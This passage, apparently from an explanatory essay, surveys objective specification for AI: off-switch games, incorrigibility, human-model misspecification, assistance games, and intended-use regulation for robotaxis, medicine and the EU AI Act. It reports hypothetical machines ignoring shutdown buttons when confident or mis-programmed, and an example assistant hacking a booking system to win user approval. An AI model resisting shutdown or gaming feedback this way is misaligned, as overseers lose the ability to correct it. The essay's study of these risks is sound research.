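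Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a cautious robot in simulation with one that took its objective literally. The training maps had only dirt, grass and targets, while 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched during training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square. The cautious robot drove into lava less often than the literal one. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

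These experiments did not use objectives written by people, and the method assumes that the true goal is close to one of the candidates it considers. The robot's caution also makes it avoid good things that are unfamiliar, so it would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. A diet program built this way would have treated the dry-weight objective as evidence about ordinary meals. It would not have recommended 200 bouillon cubes to Dantzig, but it also would not have recommended any excellent dish that he had never tried.

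The robot could ask Alice about the gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. She could also provide more evidence in advance. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate objective for each of several environments and then combines them. Writing them separately is easier, but Alice would still have to think of a volcano before she could write an objective for one.

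### Why uncertainty makes correction useful

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. The machine has to work out the goal from what the person does and says, including any corrections, so nobody has to write the objective down.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how this can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. The machine has a plan worth U to the person, but it is unsure what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide. If she allows the plan only when it is good for her, proposing it beats the machine's next best choice by

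Δ = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}.

This is the smaller of two averages, the good the plan might do and the harm it might do. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and harm.

The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and the person misjudges plans of both kinds equally often:

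| Probability that the plan is bad, according to the machine | Value of acting at once | Value of proposing to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the machine should just act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A machine's incentive to accept correction weakens as it learns and becomes surer of its plan. If it is 80% sure, it should consult even a fairly unreliable person, but if it is 99% sure, it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than 2% of the time.

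People sometimes want a machine to ignore an attempt to switch it off. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a machine that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it has the least reason to accept correction when people most need to correct it. Keeping the machine permanently unsure is not a solution either, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine with too much uncertainty would defer so often that it would be of little use.

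A programming error can also remove the incentive. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a machine has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error makes a disastrous action look attractive, and the machine takes it whatever the person says, losing 50 points. These cases are 5% of the total, so they lower the average score by 2.5 points. The most anyone can gain in the game is 2 points, so the person would do better not to play.

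Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that ignoring it will bring a large reward. The person can benefit if the programmers build the machine to obey the button directly, unless the machine can gain by avoiding situations in which the button works. Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small, carefully checked component rather than on a complete, error-free theory of human values.

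### When the model of the person is wrong

To infer a goal from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how people act on their goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much harm an error in this model does. In one experiment, people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. A machine that assumed they were competent pilots would infer that they were aiming for where they crashed.

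Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously, however small the error in the model, there is some possible person whose behaviour would lead the machine to a very wrong goal. This worst case requires the person to have odd habits at exactly the points where the machine happened to observe them.

The outlook is better if people's choices respond smoothly to their goals, so that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under a formal version of this condition,

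average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model's error is the average KL divergence between predicted and actual behaviour. Halving the model's error then halves the bound. Experiments with simulated biases and with data from ten human players fitted this pattern. As the model came closer to the way people really flew, the machine's estimate of the landing pad's position improved.

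That is encouraging, but the machine had only one number to learn, and Hong and colleagues assumed that enough data would identify the true goal. That assumption may not hold in general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simple explanations of human behaviour cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible, so someone has to add assumptions about human mistakes that don't come from the data.

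In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave after joining Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) said that keeping a machine uncertain about its goal helps when several goals fit the feedback equally well, but not when the feedback is systematically wrong. If a few emojis please users, for example, an uncertain machine need not conclude that more are always better. Her example of wrong feedback is an assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives it a thumbs up. More feedback of this kind would make the machine more confident of the wrong goal. The same distinction applies to inverse reward design.

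### Assistance games at larger scale

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant has to help a player build a house without seeing the player's plan.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next moves, and a search that uses these predictions to decide what to build.

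With simulated players, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the player's work from 245 actions to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

The choice of human model mattered here too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models of perfectly efficient players predicted real people's actions poorly. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of recorded players with some planning.

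However, every player had the complete plan on the screen, and people seldom have a complete description of what they value. The experiment also did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way, with another model judging whether the assistant has achieved the user's hidden goal. That judge could have the same weaknesses as the judges that grade answers with rubrics.

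The REVOIR method applies assistance games to language models without further training. It keeps several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the likely answers to a question, and asks the question only if the expected improvement in the result is worth the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask good questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

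Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models on ambiguous questions. These models generally asked for less clarification when they had more compute for reasoning. Language models played all the users, and real people may answer less helpfully. Even the best version left more than 40% of the cooking preferences unsatisfied.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the person and the machine together get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have got. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that seem hard.

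Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too. It also assumes that the person's preferences do not change in response to what the machine does, though they may change for other reasons. It would therefore not cover a feed algorithm that changes its users' opinions. The researchers prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences do respond to the machine.

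### Writing down more of what people value

One way to describe values more fully is to score them separately and never add the scores. Suppose the program compares the hospital ward's schedules by hours of treatment and hours of conversation. A schedule with 84 hours of treatment and 16 of conversation beats one with 50 and 16. But neither it nor a schedule with 50 hours of each beats the other, so the program has to leave that choice to the hospital. This prevents the program from trading conversation for treatment without the hospital's approval.

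The approach becomes impractical as the list of values grows. If two options differ at random on each value, one of them is better on every value in half of all comparisons when the list has two values, but in only about one in 500 when it has ten. People would then have to make almost every decision themselves. The method also doesn't protect anything missing from the list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how much harm an omission can do.

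Written principles can cover more, because a model can apply them to cases that nobody listed. Dragan's talk explains how language models have made this plausible. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away somebody's house of cards, because it would have no information that people value such things. Language models can now easily tell that people do. But she thinks developers do not know how to extract this knowledge and make it the training target. She described asking a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy. It refused when she asked for an explanation, but agreed when she asked for only a yes or no. That was in 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

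Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its model Claude should act. Unlike a rubric, it also gives reasons, which might help a model in situations that nobody listed. But the model in Dragan's example gave a good reason when she asked for one and the opposite answer when she did not, so a model that can state good reasons may not always act on them. To show that training on reasons works, developers would have to test a model on choices unlike its training examples, including choices it isn't asked to explain.

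### Extending values to new situations

Stuart Armstrong thinks that most of AI safety is the problem of moving a system from familiar situations to new ones. Developers can check a system in a set of familiar environments, which he calls E, but they then use it in a much larger set, E+, which includes environments that the system itself may create. Every proposal for safe AI needs a reason why good behaviour in E should continue in E+.

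He finds most of the reasons weak. Narrow systems are safe only if they never meet a dangerous situation. An ideal such as "respect", learned from familiar cases, only loosely limits what a system will do in unfamiliar ones. This objection also applies to written principles.

Armstrong's alternative is a maximiser that extends its values well. Suppose an AI chief executive maximises money. If it has confused money with a number in an account, it will change the number. If it understands exactly what money is, but not why people want it, it may sacrifice everything else to pile up cash. Armstrong regards these as related failures because in both the system keeps pursuing something that correlated with the real value in E, and loses the value itself in E+. A system that extrapolated well would notice when the two diverged and follow the value.

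Inverse reward design also detects this kind of split, but responds by avoiding anything unfamiliar. Armstrong wants the system to work out what people would value in unfamiliar situations, which would let it keep the pot of gold and still avoid the lava. But if the system worked this out wrongly, caution would no longer protect against the mistake.

His case needs evidence that such a system can be built. Researchers could train a system on examples where two possible values always agree, then test it on examples where they conflict and people have already recorded which one matters. A good system would choose the right value or ask which one matters. It would also have to keep doing so under strong optimisation, which tends to find the situations where its judgement is worst. Success would still be only indirect evidence of how the system would behave in environments that no one has imagined.

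### The case against a single score

Assistance games and Armstrong's maximiser both assume that some score, known or unknown, ranks the options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has, but not whether the person has one.

Human preferences may not fit a single score. Suppose someone has to choose between a promotion abroad and staying near a sick parent, and cannot say that either is better. If the two options had the same score, adding $100 to the salary would make the promotion the better choice. For most people it would not, so no single score describes their preferences. A machine that inferred a score from the final choice would assign the person an exchange rate between money and family that they don't have, and might then apply it to other decisions.

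Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that those preferences change with time and context. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan also worked on REVOIR, which uses a score in this way to plan a breakfast.

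In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) reach a similar conclusion by considering fairness. They accept that a simple score can be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but think that a score alone cannot make an algorithm fair to people who disagree about values. For instance, some people want the same rules for everyone and others want similar outcomes, and these goals generally conflict.

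They also use a theorem from statistics. Suppose someone estimates three quantities from noisy measurements and judges the estimates by their total squared error. James and Stein proved in 1961 that letting each estimate also depend on the other two measurements reduces this total on average, even though the quantities are unrelated. The total error really is smaller, so Kloumann and Tygert go too far in treating this as a sign that the total is a bad measure. But one of the estimates can become worse while the total improves, which matters a great deal if the quantities are the welfare of three different people.

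Defenders of a single score can reply that people have to act even when they cannot compare their values. The ward has only 100 nursing hours, and every schedule gives up some treatment for some conversation. A written score makes this trade-off visible, so patients and nurses can object to it. But defenders would need to show that the score fits past choices and also ranks new options as the people affected would after careful thought, including options that only a strong optimiser would find.

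Kloumann and Tygert would rather imitate the law, by prohibiting particular harms and responding quickly to new ones. They concede that this can fail if too many people push against the boundaries. This is a serious problem with strong optimisers, because a program that searches for the highest score within a set of rules pushes against all of them at once. Supporters of role-based standards would have to show that the standards hold up under such a search and are specific enough to settle hard cases. They would also need a fair way to decide whose standards apply when, for example, a hospital's patients, nurses and managers disagree about what a good scheduling assistant should do.

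## Rules on intended use in law, engineering and medicine

Regulators tend to approve a product for a stated use rather than try to decide what a machine should value. Somebody then has to notice when the product's use goes beyond the approved one. Such rules cover driverless cars, medicines and some AI systems, and they turn the idea of an intended domain into law.

### The operational design domain

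A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives the robotaxi company's domain for California. The domain covers every type of road within a mapped area, at every speed limit, at all hours of the day, and in "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo can tighten these limits at any time, for example in bad weather.

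Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, the manufacturer of a self-driving car defines the domain in which the car is meant to drive itself, and the car must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and road type. It must check these conditions before it starts driving itself, detect when one of them no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the domain. When it reaches the limit of that domain, it must turn on its hazard lights, slow to a standstill in the safest place it can find, and warn its operator if it has one. It may move off again only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

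Cars need to anticipate hazards because stopping takes distance. Under the regulation, cars should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² in these stops. At that rate, a car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) needs 17.9² / (2 × 4), or about 40 metres, to stop, and a car at 65 mph needs about 106 metres. A car at 40 mph that recognises a hazard only 20 metres ahead has to brake twice as hard to avoid hitting it.

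Rules elsewhere are similar. California adopted new ones in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A draft from a year earlier required most makers to test their cars for 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain and to certify that the cars could not drive themselves outside it (California DMV, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). An international regulation that is close to adoption would require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver's (UN News, 2026). Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026).

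### Floods, freeways and glare

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive, excluding times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, it decided to formally recall 3,791 vehicles.

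The car detected the hazard but did not stop for it. The listed conditions were also a poor guide to the danger, because a car that can drive in any amount of rain may still be unable to cross the water that rain leaves behind. A stated domain is a proxy for the conditions in which a system works, and like other proxies it can leave out something that matters.

Waymo's repair relied partly on weather controls, but a fast storm can arrive before any warning. In May, one of its cars got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. The controls worked better on 23 November, when Waymo stopped its San Francisco Bay Area service at 4 a.m. because of forecast storms and flooding. However, several of its taxis had stalled in heavy rain the week before,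 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

A regulator can also change a system's approved domain. Freeways were part of Waymo's approved domain in California until 11 November 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three robotaxis had entered a closed construction area on one freeway, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides and made corrections after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that new corrections work. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent construction-zone incidents, so the regulator acted before a serious accident, but only after the first corrections had failed.

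Driver-assistance systems support a driver without replacing one, according to the rules published on EUR-Lex, so the driver has to supervise them throughout. This works only if the driver knows when the system cannot handle the conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies entirely on cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect that glare, dust or similar conditions were impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

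In July 2026, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions were impairing the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles, and nine crashes provide little evidence of how often the system fails to detect poor visibility. The agency also suspects that such crashes are under-reported, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented a consistent search for them.

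### Approved and off-label medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug is safe and effective for the use its manufacturer proposes. Once the drug is on the market, doctors may prescribe it to any patient for any purpose. Prescribing it for an unapproved purpose is called off-label use. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* points out that the public commonly assumes the FDA has approved every use of a prescription drug. The rules for medical devices are similar. A manufacturer may market a device only for approved or cleared uses, but a doctor may use it for others.

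Off-label use is often sensible. Many drugs have never been trialled in children, so a doctor who kept to the label would have few treatments for some children. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that doctors use 50–75% of cancer therapies off-label, and that 62% of children's visits in a large outpatient study led to an off-label prescription.

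Much off-label prescribing lacks scientific support. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* cites an estimate that 21% of US prescriptions are off-label and that 73% of these have no scientific evidence behind them. By that estimate, about 15% of all US prescriptions are both off-label and unsupported. The estimate is old, and prescribing may have changed. *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs* gives the same 21% from a 2003 report, which covered only the three leading drugs in each of fifteen classes.

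A treatment without evidence may still work, and it is less clear whether off-label use does more harm. *Patterns and predictors* cites several studies that found higher rates of adverse reactions with off-label use. For children, *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* describes a review that found hints of this link but no good evidence, partly because studies define off-label use differently.

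Doctors can easily tell when they are using a treatment outside its approved domain, because they know what the label covers and what they are treating. Finding out whether the treatment works there is much harder. Suppose 40% of patients with a condition recover without treatment. A doctor who gives ten of them a useless drug has about a one in six chance of seeing at least six recover, and may well then conclude that the drug helps.

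Harm from unapproved uses can be hard to spot. In the 1990s, American doctors widely prescribed the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and phentermine together, a combination the FDA had never approved. In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic described 24 women who had developed heart valve disease while taking it, and fenfluramine came off the market that September. An individual prescriber was unlikely to have seen enough cases to notice the pattern.

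China's 2021 Physician Law allows off-label use if there is good medical evidence, no better treatment and informed consent. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* compares the first half of 2021 with the first half of 2022 in the obstetrics department of a hospital in Lianyungang. Off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 8.3% to 2.5% for outpatients and from 30% to 9% for inpatients. These figures come from one department with no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the fall.

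According to *On-Label or Off-Label?*, European doctors who prescribe off-label risk legal liability if the patient suffers an adverse event, and the patient's leaflet contains no information about the unapproved use. The system for reporting adverse reactions does cover off-label use, so regulators may notice reactions that individual doctors miss.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and its instructions, sales material and technical documentation all count as evidence of the intended use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use outside this purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". A company therefore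 cannot ignore a likely misuse just because its manual forbids it.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among them. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess and reduce the risks of its intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, and write instructions that explain its limits. This is fairly close to Wang and colleagues' demand that developers show a predictive system is not harmful before anyone uses it. An organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions and monitor the system's performance. If the organisation has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

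None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were not ready. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

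There is no record yet of the high-risk rules succeeding or failing, but the American health score suggests what they might miss. Hospitals used the score as intended, to choose patients for extra care, but it was faulty because it predicted costs. It would have passed a rule that only compared actual use with intended use. Under the Act, only the provider's risk assessment could reveal a fault like this, and only if somebody thought to compare costs with patients' health.

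### Who has to notice

| Product | Who must notice that the border has been crossed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | The car, with the company and regulator as a backstop | The car stops, and the company or regulator may narrow the domain |
| Driver assistance | The driver, helped by the car's warnings | The driver takes over |
| Medicine in the United States | The doctor | The doctor may go ahead, and the patient may never know |
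| High-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | The organisation using it | It returns to the instructions, or takes on new duties if it has changed the system's purpose |

Driverless cars have the strictest rule because stopping is usually safe and the conditions are mostly physical, so sensors can measure them. A doctor who stopped at the limit of intended use would leave some patients untreated, so medicine relies on judgement and on later reports of harm. The AI Act resembles the rules for medicine more than those for driving, because an employer's software has no sensor to detect whether a manager is using a training quiz to decide whom to dismiss.

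Waymo's repairs and the withdrawal of fenfluramine also depended on someone collecting case reports from many users. Waymo owns its cars, so it could change all 3,791 on the day of the flood. A company whose AI model runs on other people's computers does not have such reports and cannot change every copy.

### Models without a single purpose

A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software or assess a job applicant, though its developer may not have specifically intended any of these uses. The foreseeable misuses of such a model include almost anything people do with text, so a risk assessment designed for one stated use has no definite starting point.

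The AI Act deals with unintended use partly by making the organisation that changes a system's purpose responsible for the new one. Suppose a school uses an ordinary chatbot to grade its final exams. Grading is a high-risk use, so if the chatbot's developer did not intend it, the school may legally become the provider, with a provider's duties. But the school has to realise that it has changed the system's purpose, and it knows much less than the developer about how the model fails.

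The Act also places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for risks to society as a whole, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold depends on the model's strength rather than on any task, so it does not show where the model's objective fits. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

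Developers' usage policies set limits that the law does not. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for instance, banned customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and medicine without human review. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for violations and close accounts, but it usually sees only the request. The same request for a summary of forty CVs could come from an employer who wants a reminder before interviewing everyone or from one who will reject thirty applicants based on the answer.

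Critics disagree about how much responsibility the EU's AI Act should place on developers of general-purpose AI. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and dozens of other signatories urged the EU not to let these developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, arguing that they make choices about data and design that later users cannot undo. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. More than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties.

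The high-risk rules were then delayed by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and one year for systems built into products. That timing alone does not show regulatory capture, since the missing standards were a real obstacle. AI Now's argument is strongest for faults that a customer could not discover, such as a tendency to flatter, and weaker for tasks the developer never heard about. Dividing the duties accordingly would make sense, but it requires developers to tell customers where their models fail, which developers often learn only after release.

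### Stating values and counting costs to others

Some researchers want people to examine an optimiser's purpose before arguing about where its intended domain ends. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) follow an optimisation from the choice of model through measurement and computing to its use, and identify value choices at every stage. They worry that a decision can look neutral because a calculation produced it. The model alone may not show whether an omission was careless or deliberate. If a shirt company minimises the cost of its textiles and ends up with a dangerous factory, one has to ask what its managers knew to tell which it was.

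Whether a value becomes the objective or a constraint can matter as much as whether it appears at all. Laufer and colleagues compare a bus company that maximises profit, subject to a minimum service for poor districts, with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Here is an invented version, with 100 bus trips a day to divide between two routes:

| | City-centre route | Poor district |
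|---|---|---|
| Profit per trip | $300 | −$50 |
| Passengers per trip with no other transport | 10 | 40 |

A company that must run at least 20 trips to the poor district will run exactly 20, make $23,000 a day and carry 1,600 people who have no alternative. An agency that maximises the number of these passengers without losing money will run 85 trips there, carry 3,550 of them and make $250. Both plans are optimal, include access and cost, and use the same data. Laufer and colleagues observe that a constraint gives an optimiser no reason to do more than the minimum.

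Making a value the objective can be just as wrong. For example, a car company that says it puts safety first would never let its cars leave the car park if safety were its only objective.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, focus on externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside the decision. They use economic methods to identify who was affected and by how much, and systems thinking to trace how one effect leads to another and decide when to include it in the optimisation. They apply this to three kinds of bad practice: ignorance, error and putting short-term goals first. In the bus example, the company might discover that residents without a bus miss medical appointments and later need ambulances. The city pays for the ambulances, so the cost would not appear in the company's accounts.

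Either method could have helped in New York, where officials could cite the response-time models as an apparently objective reason to close fire stations. But someone still has to decide how much weight each harm deserves, and an authority that wants a particular answer can choose weights that produce it. The people affected need some way to challenge the weights.

No public authority appears to have adopted either framework as a whole, though parts of them have precedents, such as the revised New Haven fire study that took medical calls into account. The AI Act will require something like Laufer and colleagues' first step on a much larger scale. From December 2027, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have to state in the technical documentation what each system is designed to optimise for. In a case like the health score, the stated objective would be "future medical costs".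 Providers will have to show the documentation to regulators on request, but not to patients.
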